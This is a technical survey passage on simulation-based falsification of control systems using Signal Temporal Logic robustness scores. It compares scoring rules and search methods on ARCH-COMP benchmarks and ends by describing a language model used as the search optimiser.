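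Cumulative robustness adds scores over time without dividing by the length of the interval. Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues (2019), in *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics*, give the example "x lies between 1 and 3 at some point in the next ten steps". Two signals reach a margin of 1, so min-max gives them the same score. The signal that enters the region sooner and stays longer has a cumulative score of 7.5, compared with 2.5 for the other. The rule was designed for controllers that should reach a target quickly and stay there. A falsifier would minimise the same score, looking for inputs that keep x out of the region for longer.

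### Conditions for soundness

Chen and colleagues' 2026 framework covers many of these rules. It scores each formula by adding a positive part, which should be above 0 only if the formula is true, and a negative part, which should be below 0 only if the formula is false. For a predicate h ≥ 0, these parts are usually max(h, 0) and min(h, 0).

The framework then uses two kinds of combination, applied to the sizes of the parts:

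- A *strict* combination is above 0 only if all its inputs are, like the minimum or the product.
- A *loose* combination is above 0 only if at least one input is, like the maximum or the sum.

| Formula | Positive part | Negative part |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | strict | loose |
| φ or ψ | loose | strict |
| always φ | strict over all instants | loose over all instants |
| eventually φ | loose over all instants | strict over all instants |

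The table follows from when each formula is true or false. "φ and ψ" is true only if both φ and ψ are true, so its positive part needs a strict combination. It is false if either is false, so its negative part can use a loose one. "Not" swaps the positive and negative parts and reverses their signs. For "until", the positive part is loose over the candidate instants and the negative part is strict.

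The paper lists seven conditions of this kind and proves that any rule that meets them is sound. This makes it easy to design new rules. One example uses the minimum as the strict combination and the sum as the loose one. However, if a formula contains only predicates, "and" and "always", this rule gives safe trajectories the same scores as min-max, so masking remains.

Using the product as the strict combination makes the score sensitive to every instant, but the score can become extreme. For example, a margin of 2 at each of 1,024 instants gives a product too large for standard double-precision arithmetic to store.

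Soundness alone does not make a score useful either. The minimum can also replace every loose combination and still meet all seven conditions, but "always φ" then scores 0 unless φ fails at every instant, so the search gets no guidance.

*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) uses averages as loose combinations. Its cryptographic method is designed to let a tester and a manufacturer compute a score without revealing the formula or the trajectory to each other. It uses averages because additions take much less work than comparisons in this method.

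One alternative scores "φ or ψ" as the average of the scores of its two parts, with negative values set to 0. Margins of 400 and 200 feet give a score of 300, and reducing either margin lowers it. A trajectory with positive standard robustness also gets a positive score under this rule, and all others get 0. The score therefore shows how close a safe run is to a violation, but not how severe a violation is. Unlike in standard robustness, the score of "neither φ nor ψ" is not the negative of the score of "φ or ψ".

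### A counterexample to a published soundness claim

Chen and colleagues found that cumulative robustness does not meet their conditions, although Haghighi and colleagues had claimed that it was sound. Their counterexample is a signal x with the values 1, 3 and −5 at times 0, 1 and 2, and the formula

not ((x ≥ 0) until[0,2] (x ≥ 2))

The "until" part is true because x reaches 3 at time 1 and is not negative before then, so the whole formula is false and should have a negative score.

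An earlier paper, Jeannin, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic*, lists the operations in the cumulative rule. To compute the negative part of "until", the rule takes the larger of two shortfalls at each candidate instant and adds the results:

| Time | x | Shortfall from x ≥ 2 | Largest shortfall from x ≥ 0 so far | Larger of the two |
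|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

The sum is 8, so the negative part of "until" is −8. Its positive part is 1. "Not" flips both signs, so the whole formula has a positive part of 8 and a negative part of −1. The total is 8 − 1 = 7, a positive score for a false formula.

The error comes from using a sum where the conditions require a strict combination. "Until" fails only if every candidate instant fails, so the 0 at time 1 should make the whole result 0. Chen and colleagues propose keeping the sum for the positive part of "until" and using the min-max rule for the negative part. The formula then scores −1, which has the correct sign.

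The same error affects much simpler requirements if "always" is defined as "not eventually not". The positive part of "always gap above 2 m" is then the sum of all positive margins, even when the car breaks the requirement. In the running example with a delay of 0.4 s, the margins are 15.2, 7.2, 0.2 and −2 m. The positive part is 22.6 and the negative part is −2, so the run scores 20.6 even though the car hits the pedestrian.

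### What an unsound score costs a search

A search that recognises counterexamples by their negative scores simulates this collision, doesn't count it as a counterexample, and continues. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested a smoothed version of the cumulative rule. The scores changed during the search but never fell below 0, and the search reported no counterexample on any of five benchmarks.

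As with hand-written objectives, a separate check for violations prevents such misses but does not correct the direction of the search. Under the flawed rule, a car that stands 3.5 m from a pedestrian for the whole run has a margin of 1.5 m at each of the four instants and scores 6. The collision scores 20.6, so a search that minimises the score selects the stationary car over the collision.

### Smooth minimum and maximum

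The minimum and maximum have kinks where a different input takes over. Smooth versions replace them with

smooth max(a₁, …, aₘ) = (1/β) ln(exp(βa₁) + … + exp(βaₘ))

smooth min(a₁, …, aₘ) = −smooth max(−a₁, …, −aₘ)

where a larger β gives a closer approximation. For margins of 1 and 3, the smooth minimum is 0.87 with β = 1 and almost exactly 1 with β = 10. A small β therefore lets the larger margin influence the score, while a large β brings masking back.

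The smooth maximum of m values exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(m)/β, and the smooth minimum falls below the true minimum by at most the same amount. For "always" over 1,000 instants with β = 10, the error can reach 0.69 in the margin's units.

The mistakes that smoothing causes depend on the formula. If a formula contains only predicates, "and" and "always", the smooth score is never above the true one, so violations still score negative, but some safe runs do too. With "or" and "eventually", a real violation can get a positive score. For example, if both parts of an "or" fail by 0.05, the smooth maximum with β = 10 is −0.05 + 0.07 = 0.02. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) reports that earlier smooth approximations allowed faster search but lost soundness, completeness or both.

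Smoothing the positive part of a predicate causes another error. The smooth version of max(x, 0) is (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)), which is above 0 even when x is negative. At x = −0.1 with β = 10, it is about 0.03. If x stays at −0.1 for 1,000 instants, these values give "eventually x ≥ 0" a positive part of about 31, although x never reaches 0. The repaired cumulative rule therefore also needs an exact positive part.

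Chen and colleagues offer a smooth, sound alternative that maps a margin x to 0 when x ≤ 0 and to x·exp(−1/x) when x > 0, with a mirror image for the negative part. Its drawback is extreme flatness near the limit, where a margin of 0.1 scores only about 0.000005. Combined with the ordinary minimum and maximum, it ranks all trajectories exactly as standard robustness does, so Nelder-Mead, which only compares scores, would make the same moves with either.

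A smooth scoring rule helps when the search can compute gradients, which measure how the score changes with each part of the disturbance. Computing them requires the derivatives of the score with respect to the trajectory and of the trajectory with respect to the disturbance. A smooth rule provides the first. The second requires derivatives of the simulator and of any learned component. These are usually available for neural networks, but not for many simulators.

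Min-max robustness also has a gradient almost everywhere, but that gradient depends on only one predicate at one instant. If two margins are 1 and 3, the minimum gives a weight of 1 to changes in the first and 0 to changes in the second. The smooth minimum with β = 1 gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the search can work on both. Haghighi and colleagues could use such gradients because they had a smooth mathematical model of the system, and tools for training neural networks have a similar advantage. *GradSTL*, by Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, provides smooth STL scores for learning, with formal proofs that the scores are sound and the derivatives are correct.

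For a black box, the search would have to estimate the gradient from extra simulations, typically one per dimension, which means ten per step in the throttle-and-brake problem. A smooth score also doesn't make the system under test smooth. If a small change in an image makes the detector miss a pedestrian, the trajectory jumps, and so does the score.

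## Which encoding finds violations in the fewest simulations?

No scoring rule needs the fewest simulations on every problem. A graded score, which measures the margin of safety, saves many simulations when violations are rare and the score falls as the search approaches them. A pass/fail score does about as well when violations are common or the graded score is flat. The search method often matters as much as the score. Most of the evidence comes from one small set of shared benchmarks.

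### The ARCH-COMP benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test or verify systems combining software and physics. *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for falsification. Each team runs its tool ten times on every requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run, and submits the inputs that caused violations so that they can be checked. The report lists the falsification rate (the number of successful runs out of ten) and the mean and median number of simulations. The baseline is uniform random sampling.

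The mean covers successful runs only, so it can flatter a search that rarely succeeds. A fairer figure is the expected number of simulations per violation when an engineer restarts the search until it succeeds:

m + C(1 − p)/p

Here p is the success rate, m is the mean number of simulations in successful runs, and C is the cap on simulations per run, which every failed run is assumed to reach. With C = 1,500, a search that succeeds in one run out of ten, after 10 simulations, needs 10 + 1,500 × 9 = 13,510 simulations per violation, while a search that always succeeds after 100 simulations needs only 100.

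The best-known model is the car with an automatic transmission. Its inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. Teams may choose their own input format or use a fixed one, in which throttle and brake change at most every five seconds. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, still list the same transmission requirements:

| Name | Requirement |
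|---|---|
| AT1 | Speed stays below 120 for 20 s |
| AT2 | The engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s |
| AT51 to AT54 | During the first 30 s, a car that shifts into gear 1 (2, 3, 4) stays in it for 2.5 s |
| AT6a to AT6c | If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 35 for 4 s (50 for 8 s, 65 for 20 s) |

STL has no symbol for a gear shift, so the formula for AT51 describes one as "not in first gear now, but in first gear within 0.1 s".

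### A speed limit and a gear change

Chen and colleagues tested six scores on nine of these requirements, using the Nelder-Mead search in Breach, with ten runs for each pairing of score and requirement and a cap of 300 simulations. The table shows four of the scores. Sum-Min uses the minimum as its strict combination and the sum as its loose one. The formula above gives the number of simulations per violation for AT1.

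| Score | AT1: successes out of 10 | AT1: mean simulations | AT1: cost per violation | AT51: mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 8 | 151.4 | 226 | 34.1 |
| Additive | 5 | 156.2 | 456 | 36.4 |
| Sum-Min | 9 | 173.6 | 207 | 9.7 |
| Pass/fail | 0 | – | – | 8.1 |

All four scores succeeded in all ten runs on AT51.

Violations of AT1 are extremely rare, because the car's speed exceeds 120 only with almost full throttle and hardly any braking. Lidén Eddeland, Miremadi and Åkesson (2020), in *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification*, found none in 50 random searches of 300 simulations each. With no violations in these 15,000 simulations, the true rate for random inputs is probably below 1 in 5,000. But peak speed rises with the throttle, so a search can use a graded score, unlike a pass/fail score, to tell which changes help.

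AT51 differs in two ways. Random sampling finds a violation after about 20 simulations, so there is little to gain from guidance. The min-max score also gives hardly any guidance, because it measures margins in gear numbers, not seconds. A car that leaves first gear after 2.6 s is close to a violation but scores no lower than one that stays in first gear for 10 s.

The 2020 study supports this explanation. With the search method CMA-ES, min-max and pass/fail had identical success rates and mean simulation counts on all four gear requirements, so the two scores evidently gave the search the same information.

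Chance probably explains part of the gap between 8.1 and 34.1 simulations. If each random input has a 1 in 20 chance of breaking AT51, the mean of ten runs typically differs from the true mean of 20 by about 6. Either result would be unusual on its own, but Chen and colleagues' table has 54 entries, so some unusual results are likely. The order also reverses on AT52, where min-max took 11.8 simulations and pass/fail took 16.8. The gap is weak evidence that min-max slows the search, but these results give no evidence that it helps.

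Chance also affects the AT1 results. Each safe run on AT1 gets the same score from Sum-Min as from min-max, because the formula consists of one "always" and one predicate, so the difference between 9 and 8 successes cannot come from the scores. The additive score's 5 successes are not clearly worse either. If two scores both had a 65% success rate, ten runs of each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. With 50 runs each, the 2020 study found almost no difference under Nelder-Mead, with success rates of 86% for min-max and 84% for additive. The failure of pass/fail is well supported, because in that study it also had no successes in 50 runs with three of the four search methods, and succeeded in only 6% of runs with CMA-ES.

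### The same scores under four search methods

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tested three scores with each of four search methods on 19 benchmark requirements, with 50 runs per combination and a cap of 300 simulations. The search methods were simulated annealing, CMA-ES, Nelder-Mead and SNOBFIT, which fits simple local models to the scores and also samples unexplored regions. The table shows the published success rates averaged over all 19 requirements.

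| Search method | Min-max | Additive | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 68% | 63% | 59% |
| SNOBFIT | 76% | 77% | 71% |
| CMA-ES | 68% | 72% | 42% |
| Nelder-Mead | 72% | 68% | 60% |

Pass/fail ranks last with every method, but random sampling reaches 66%, which is close to several of the guided searches and above one of them. This is mainly because many of the benchmarks are easy. Random sampling succeeded in at least 92% of runs on 12 of the 19 requirements. Every combination failed on two others, which leaves only five requirements where a score could make much difference.

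Guidance clearly helps on AT1 and on F16, a benchmark in which a simulated fighter jet has to recover from a bad orientation without hitting the ground. On F16, SNOBFIT found a crash in 40% of runs with min-max and 6% with pass/fail, while CMA-ES found one in 32% with min-max and 2% with pass/fail. Random sampling found one in 2% of runs.

The opposite happened on CC5, a nested requirement on the gaps in a line of five cars. SNOBFIT succeeded in 54% of runs with pass/fail scores, 28% with additive scores and 10% with min-max scores. Random sampling succeeded in 36%, so the graded scores apparently led SNOBFIT away from violations. With Nelder-Mead, min-max was the best of the three, at 32%.

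The ranking of two graded scores can also flip with the search method, so a comparison that uses only one method may not hold for others. On AT54, the additive score raised the success rate of CMA-ES from 38% to 76% but lowered that of simulated annealing from 88% to 58%.

The results depend partly on what each method does when all scores are equal. SNOBFIT keeps spreading its samples, so with a pass/fail score it still works as a reasonable random search. CMA-ES depends on differences between scores. Its successful pass/fail runs on AT54 took only 15 simulations on average, so it either found a violation very early or failed to find one. The version of Nelder-Mead in this study starts with 100 random simulations, and the score doesn't affect runs that end before then. Its averages of 17, 14 and 18 simulations for the three scores on AT51 therefore differ mostly by chance.

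### Where the additive score gains and loses

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues' paper on Valued Booleans used simulated annealing, with 20 runs of up to 1,000 simulations per setting. The table shows how many runs succeeded in some of the most instructive cases.

| Requirement | Min-max | Additive | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine reaches 2,000 rpm within 40 s | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| The gears never follow a given sequence | 4 | 15 | 4 |
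| In fourth gear with throttle between 45 and 50, the engine stays below 3,500 rpm | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| After a shift, the car stays in gear for a given time | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| The fuel mixture stays within 17% of its target | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| An artificial switched system keeps its output at 0 or more | 3 | 3 | 20 |

To break the 2,000 rpm requirement, the search has to keep the engine slow for the whole 40 s. Min-max uses only the highest engine speed. The additive score sums the excess over 2,000 rpm across time, so slowing the engine at any moment lowers it.

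The gear sequence shows the same effect more clearly. A violation requires first gear during the first second, second gear from 2 to 4 s, and so on through five intervals. Valued Booleans give a comparison such as "gear equals 1" a fixed margin K, whether it is true or false. Under min-max, the requirement therefore scores K until every interval has the right gear, so the score is effectively pass/fail. The matching 4 successes are consistent with this. The additive score is K times the total time spent in a wrong gear, so each interval the search gets right lowers it.

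In the additive version of "if A then B", the framework multiplies the margin of A by a constant, to steer the search toward making A happen before it works on B. The gain from 0 to 19 successes for fourth gear may come from this constant as well as from the sums.

The additive score uses more information than min-max but does not always find violations in fewer simulations. On the fuel requirement with a tolerance of 16%, both scores almost always found a violation, but min-max needed about 313 simulations per violation and the additive score about 620. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues suggest that when one part of a requirement is much easier to break than the others, the additive score dilutes the useful margin with irrelevant ones.

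They built the switched system to defeat graded scores. It has two constant inputs u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1, and its output is

−2(u₁ + u₂) − 5 if both inputs are at least 0.9, and 2((u₁ + 1)² + (u₂ + 1)²) otherwise

Among safe runs, the output is smallest when both inputs are 0, but violations occur only near the opposite corner, so lowering the score moves the search away from them. Learned components can cause a similar problem if they fail abruptly in a region where all nearby runs look safe.

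The pass/fail encoding found a violation in all 20 runs but took 373 simulations on average. Independent random sampling would need 100 on average, because the violating corner covers 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the input space. Simulated annealing with a pass/fail score is slower because it is a random walk, which revisits the same neighbourhood more often than independent sampling does. A pass/fail run is therefore not a substitute for a random-sampling baseline.

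The paper's figures for an analogue-to-digital converter need caution. The successes of pass/fail fall from 20 to 4 when the input range widens from ±0.35 to ±0.45, although the wider range contains every input of the narrower one. Swapping the two outer columns for pass/fail and additive would remove the contradiction and make the figures consistent with the paper's separate test of the part of the requirement that fails most easily.

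### A map of two scores for cruise control

Ramezani and colleagues mapped two scores over the whole input space of their adaptive cruise control example, whereas a search history shows only the points that one search visited. They took 20 values across the range of each input, the lead car's acceleration and its later braking, and simulated all 400 combinations.

They compared min-max with a mean-based score that goes back to *Objective functions for falsification of signal temporal logic properties in cyber-physical systems* (Eddeland, Fabian and Åkesson, 2017), which covers systems whose discrete behaviour makes standard robustness a poor objective function. The two scores had the same sign at every point.

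Min-max is flat where the lead car speeds away, so a Nelder-Mead search that starts there has no direction to follow. The map does not show how many fewer simulations a search would need with the mean, because Ramezani and colleagues ran no search and did not aim to compare efficiency.

The study also changed the requirement from a gap above zero to a gap large enough that the following car can stop if the lead car brakes as hard as possible. With both cars at 25 m/s and the study's values for reaction time and braking, this gap is about 26 m. In the crash the study describes, the gap became smaller than required after about 14 s, and the cars collided at about 22 s. The stricter requirement is easier to violate, but a run may violate it without a crash, so finding a violation in fewer simulations does not mean that the search finds crashes sooner.

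### Switching between scores during a search

Computing a second score from a finished simulation usually costs little compared with running another simulation. Ramezani, Lidén Eddeland and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Objective Functions for Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, used this to build a Nelder-Mead search that computes both min-max and additive scores for every run and chooses which one to follow:

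1. It ranks all points tried so far, once by each score.
2. For each ranking, it takes the best n + 1 points, where n is the number of inputs.
3. It measures how much the score varies among those points.
4. It makes its next move using the score that varies more.

This keeps the search from following a score that has become flat. A second version compares slopes, dividing the difference between the highest and lowest scores by the distance between the two points.

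The test covered 21 settings of requirements for the transmission, the converter and the switched system, with 20 runs of up to 1,000 simulations each. Averaged over the settings, each score on its own succeeded in 81% to 82% of runs. Switching by variance raised this to 87%, and switching by slope raised it to 84%.

Switching between the two scores helped in some cases and hurt in others. On the converter with its narrowest input range, switching by variance succeeded in 85% of runs, compared with 55% for min-max alone and 20% for additive alone. On the fourth-gear requirement with a limit of 3,500 rpm, the additive score alone succeeded in 90% of runs, switching by variance in 60%, and switching by slope in only 15%, which was worse than either score alone.

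The published rules for choosing between scores compare raw variances or slopes, so they are also sensitive to scale. Multiplying a score by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 without adding any information. If a run has a constant margin of 3 for 30 s, min-max gives 3 and the additive score gives 3/30 = 0.1, so the rule can favour min-max only because its values are larger. Comparing relative changes, as the bandit method does with its hill-climbing gain, would avoid this.

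### Hand-written objectives against robustness

ATheNA, a testing tool that takes part in ARCH-COMP, lets an engineer add a hand-written objective to robustness. Its search minimises the weighted average

w × robustness + (1 − w) × hand-written objective

using simulated annealing. At w = 1 only the formula guides the search, and at w = 0 only the engineer's objective does. The sign of the average no longer shows whether the requirement holds, so the formula still has to decide what counts as a violation.

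For the competition, ATheNA's developers reverse-engineered the model and wrote a separate objective for each requirement. They chose w according to their confidence in each part. Most of these objectives describe inputs the developers expected to cause a violation, so they contain far more knowledge than a general measure such as miss distance.

The table compares ATheNA's 2024 results with those of random sampling, using the fixed input format. CC4 is another requirement for the line of five cars. In NN, a neural network moves a magnet to a target position. Each result gives the number of successful runs out of ten and the mean number of simulations in those runs.

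| Requirement | w | What the hand-written objective favours | ATheNA | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0.4 | High throttle, little braking | 0 | 0 |
| AT51 | 0 | Throttle near 35%, 0% and 50% in turn, hard braking | 10 (106) | 10 (20.5) |
| AT52 | 0.5 | High throttle for 8 s | 10 (19) | 10 (74.1) |
| AT6c | 0.8 | Average throttle near 45%, little braking | 10 (194.5) | 10 (326.8) |
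| CC4 | 0.5 | A small gap between the last two cars | 2 (514) | 0 |
| NN | 0.2 | A low target position at 20 s | 10 (49.7) | 10 (277.2) |

Expert knowledge seems to help on AT52, AT6c and NN, but not on AT1. The AT1 objective describes the right way to cause a violation, but it rewards only a higher value of the lowest throttle setting, so raising any other setting leaves it unchanged. The same masking affects min-max. On CC4, where the hand-written objective is an actual miss distance, ATheNA found two violations and random sampling found none, a difference too small to rule out chance.

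The result for AT51, where the hand-written objective acts alone, looks worse than random sampling, possibly because of the search method. In the four-solver study by Lidén Eddeland and colleagues, simulated annealing also took about 80 simulations on AT51 with min-max, while random sampling took 20. The two experiments used different input formats, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

A hand-written objective tailored to one input format can also hinder the search when the format changes. The objective for NN is based on the assumption that the target position at 20 s matters. When Khandait and colleagues let teams choose their own input format, ATheNA used the same objective and needed 386 simulations on average and failed once, while random sampling needed 38.6.

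None of these results isolates the effect of the encoding. That would require running the same search on the same requirement with w = 0, w = 1 and a value in between, but the competition results contain only one weight per requirement. The 2026 edition keeps the weights for these requirements. The reported numbers also leave out the simulations and working hours spent reverse-engineering each model, which a fair comparison would count.

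### Systems with neural controllers

Few of the systems in these comparisons have learned components. The transmission, fuel controller, converter and cruise control have none, and only two of the six models in the four-solver study contain a neural network.

One example is the magnet controller, which must bring the magnet close to a new target within about two seconds and keep it there for one second. The search chooses three target positions. The table gives the success rates over 50 runs. Random sampling succeeded in 92% of them.

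| Search method | Min-max | Additive | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| SNOBFIT | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CMA-ES | 96% | 100% | 14% |
| Nelder-Mead | 56% | 26% | 14% |

The best guided searches barely improved on random sampling, and Nelder-Mead did much worse with every score. Min-max did twice as well as the additive score with Nelder-Mead, but the choice between them made no practical difference with SNOBFIT, so a comparison made with one optimizer may not hold for another.

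The other model is a steam condenser with a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier inputs. It can't be used to compare the scores, because none of the twelve combinations of score and search method found a violation in any of the 50 runs, and neither did random sampling.

The 2026 benchmark set that Khandait and colleagues describe also includes five synthetic benchmarks in which the whole system is a model trained on example signals. These benchmarks have one or two input signals and requirements such as "b stays below 20 for 24 s". Like the magnet and the condenser, they receive a few numbers over time, whereas a pedestrian detector receives images with thousands of pixels.

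## What can a search use besides the final score?

Besides the final score, a search can use scores computed during the run, a model of the system learned from earlier runs, and the structure of the formula. On the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, tools that use this information often find a violation within ten simulations where random sampling takes hundreds. However, some of the most striking results come from requirements that a few extreme inputs would probably violate anyway.

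### Scores for unfinished runs

Corso and colleagues point out that a search can compute upper and lower bounds on robustness before a trajectory is complete. One way is to replace each value not yet simulated with the range it could take, then compute the lowest and highest robustness still possible.

Take the brake-within-a-second formula, always[0,2] (if gap < 15 then eventually[0,1] (braking ≥ 3)), and the running example. Suppose the gap can lie anywhere between 0 and 20.4 m and braking anywhere between 0 and 8 m/s². The bounds then develop as follows:

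| Simulated up to (s) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5.4 |
| 1 | −3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |

After one second, the pedestrian is within 15 m and the car is braking too gently. Full braking at t = 2 would still give this instant a score of 8 − 3 = 5, which is the upper bound. The lower bound is −3, the score if the car doesn't brake at all from then on. Once the car brakes at 6 m/s² at t = 2, the score is 3, and nothing in the last second can change it.

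The stricter brake-at-once formula has an upper bound of −1 after one second, so every continuation violates it, and the search can stop the simulation and report a counterexample. The search can also abandon a run once the lower bound is above 0, because that run can no longer produce a violation. For "always gap above 2 m", the lower bound never rises above 0 before the end, since a collision remains possible until then. Stopping early shortens individual simulations, but the usual count of simulations does not reflect this.

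### What reinforcement learning has to remember

Bounds and partial scores matter most to methods that build a disturbance step by step, because a reward at every step is easier to learn from than one at the end. For "always gap above 2 m", let mₜ be the smallest margin up to step t. A natural reward for step t is

mₜ₋₁ − mₜ

In the running example, the margins are 18.4, 10.4, 3.4 and 0.4, so the rewards are 8, 7 and 3. They add up to 18, which is the initial margin minus the final robustness. Maximising the total reward from a given starting point therefore minimises the robustness.

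But this reward depends on the past. If the gap is now 10 m and has never been smaller, closing it to 8 m earns a reward of 2. If it was 5 m earlier in the run, the same move earns nothing. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action must determine the distribution of the next state and reward, so the state must include the smallest margin so far as well as the positions and speeds. The driving study of Koren and colleagues avoided this by penalising the distance at the end of the run, but this ignores earlier near misses.

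Tracking a deadline takes more memory, because two cars can have the same gap, speed and braking when one has 0.8 s left to respond and the other has 0.1 s. A timer is enough to decide whether the car misses its deadline, but the exact robustness also depends on how far the pedestrian was inside the limit at each recent instant and how hard the car has braked since. With a time step of 0.01 s and a one-second deadline, this can require storing about 100 past values of each signal, and every added value makes the policy harder to learn.

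CRLFal, a reinforcement learning tool that entered ARCH-COMP in 2026, computes a reward from each partial trajectory. According to Khandait and colleagues, this reward reflects how much the system's current behaviour contributes to violating the formula. They describe the policy as receiving only the system's current outputs. Unless those outputs include something like a timer, the policy would choose the same input for both cars above.

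### Intermediate goals

Sometimes the final score is uninformative because the last event erases the effect of everything before it. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo, 2017) illustrates this with a counter that receives a number between −1 and 1 at each step. The counter goes up by one if the number lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and otherwise returns to zero. The requirement is that the counter has not reached 6 after six steps.

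A violation requires all six inputs to be in the narrow range, which happens on average in one of 15,625 random attempts. If the last input is outside the range, the counter ends at zero whatever the first five inputs were, so a search can't use the final score to recognize good early inputs and keep them.

Akazaki and colleagues add five intermediate formulas, such as "after three steps the counter has not reached 3". They link them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities, in which a later formula can fail only if the earlier ones have failed. The search then has guidance on the early inputs too. A search that settled one input at a time would need about five attempts for each, or about 30 in total.

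However, someone has to supply the network, which here encodes how the program works. A tester of a true black box would not know this. The authors describe their experimental results as preliminary.

### Searching a learned model

Other tools learn a fast approximation of the system, called a surrogate, and search it for a disturbance that causes a violation. They then simulate the proposed disturbance on the real system. If it causes no violation there, they add the new trajectory to their data and improve the surrogate. Only runs of the real system count towards the simulation budget.

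**FReaK** learns a linear model of up to 20 quantities computed from the system's signals. Such a model can represent some nonlinear behaviour. Suppose x halves at every step and the next value of y is 0.9y + x². This system becomes linear when x² is treated as a third quantity alongside x and y, because x² falls to a quarter of its value at every step. FReaK computes the set of states its model can reach and translates the STL formula into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. To break "speed stays below 120", for example, yes/no variables can select the moment at which the speed exceeds the limit. A solver then finds the model's trajectory with the lowest robustness.

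The linear model is usually inexact. For most nonlinear systems, no finite set of quantities evolves exactly linearly, and the approximation struggles with systems that have several equilibria or repeating cycles (*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*). FReaK's time step is also coarse. It usually equals the spacing of the input's control points, which is 10 seconds for a 100-second run with ten points (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*).

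**FalCAuN** learns a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads one input symbol at a time and outputs another. For the transmission, it allows throttle values of 0, 50 and 100 and brake values of 0 and 325, and chooses a new pair every two seconds. Ten choices give about 60 million possible input sequences. A model checker, a program that examines all behaviours of an automaton, can search these sequences without further simulations. The same automaton can be used to check several requirements. Its output symbols record only which side of each threshold in the formula a signal is on, not how far the signal is from the threshold. FalCAuN cannot handle very short deadlines such as 0.05 s, and it can miss what happens between control points. For this reason, the competition's independent check failed to confirm some of its reported violations.

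**FalConN**, the method proposed in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, uses a nonlinear surrogate. It trains a small neural network to predict how fast each signal changes, then searches for a short algebraic expression that approximates the network. The expression has exact derivatives, so a gradient-based solver can choose the whole input signal at once. The solver maximises the robustness of "not φ", the negation of the requirement, using smooth versions of minimum and maximum.

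The study tested FalConN on the neural magnet controller, with ten runs per requirement and at most ten simulations per run. The table compares it with FReaK's results from the 2024 competition, which allowed up to 1,500 simulations per run. NN requires the magnet to settle near its target, NNβ is the same with a wider tolerance, and NNx describes in detail how the magnet should move during the first three seconds. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of ten and the mean number of simulations in those runs.

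| Requirement | FalConN | FReaK, free input format | FReaK, fixed input format |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10 (3.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (37.2) |
| NNβ | 10 (2.4) | 10 (30.9) | 10 (534.0) |
| NNx | 6 (4.8) | 10 (192.3) | 10 (165.3) |

The comparison favours FalConN because FalConN solved an easier problem. The competition's free format lets the target for NN jump at most once every three seconds, and the fixed format allows only three constant segments in 40 seconds. FalConN could change the target every 0.2 seconds. Its counterexamples for NN and NNβ move the target repeatedly, so the magnet never has time to settle. The format also made a large difference for FReaK, which needed about 18 times as many simulations under the fixed format as under the free one.

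The smoothing was also very coarse. With the study's setting of β = 2, the smooth maximum over the 181 instants in the outer "always" can be off by ln(181)/2 = 2.6, while the target position ranges only from 1 to 3. The smooth score still gave the solver a useful direction, and a result counted as a violation only if it was one in the real simulation. FalConN does not yet handle systems that switch between modes, such as a car changing gear.

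### Several requirements at once

One simulation gives a score for every requirement on the system. Conjunctive Bayesian optimisation uses these scores by joining the requirements with "and" and searching for a run that violates at least one. When a requirement fails, the method removes it and continues with the rest. It also models how the requirements depend on each other. For example, full throttle raises both a car's speed and its engine speed, so a run that nearly breaks the engine speed limit also gives information about the car's speed limit.

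In ARCH-COMP 2025, the method had 1,500 simulations in total to falsify all ten transmission requirements, whereas other tools could use up to 1,500 for each. Khandait and colleagues report that it sampled 100 points before its model chose any, so the model contributes little on requirements that random sampling falsifies within a few dozen simulations. With a single requirement, the method is ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

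### A language model as the search method

The falsifier of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, called LLM-Falsifier, replaces the numerical optimiser with a large language model. Each round has four steps:

1. A program writes a prompt that describes the task and lists the ten most recent attempts.
2. The language model proposes one disturbance, such as ten throttle and brake values.
3. The simulator runs it, and a monitor computes the min-max robustness.
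4. If the score is negative, the search stops. Otherwise the attempt joins the list.

The first proposal comes from the prompt alone, before any simulation. To find out which information helps, the study compared four prompts, each of which adds to the one before:

- MP1 gives numbered inputs and the score of each attempt.
- MP2 adds the STL formula and names such as "throttle" and "speed".
- MP3 adds the output signals at a few points in time.
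- MP4 adds the critical time, the moment that fixes the robustness score, and the signal values at that moment.

Minimum and maximum each select one value, so a program can trace the score back to the predicate that produced it. At "and", the program follows the part with the lower score. At "always", it follows the instant with the lowest score, and at "eventually", the instant with the highest. It repeats these steps through nested formulas until it reaches the predicate.

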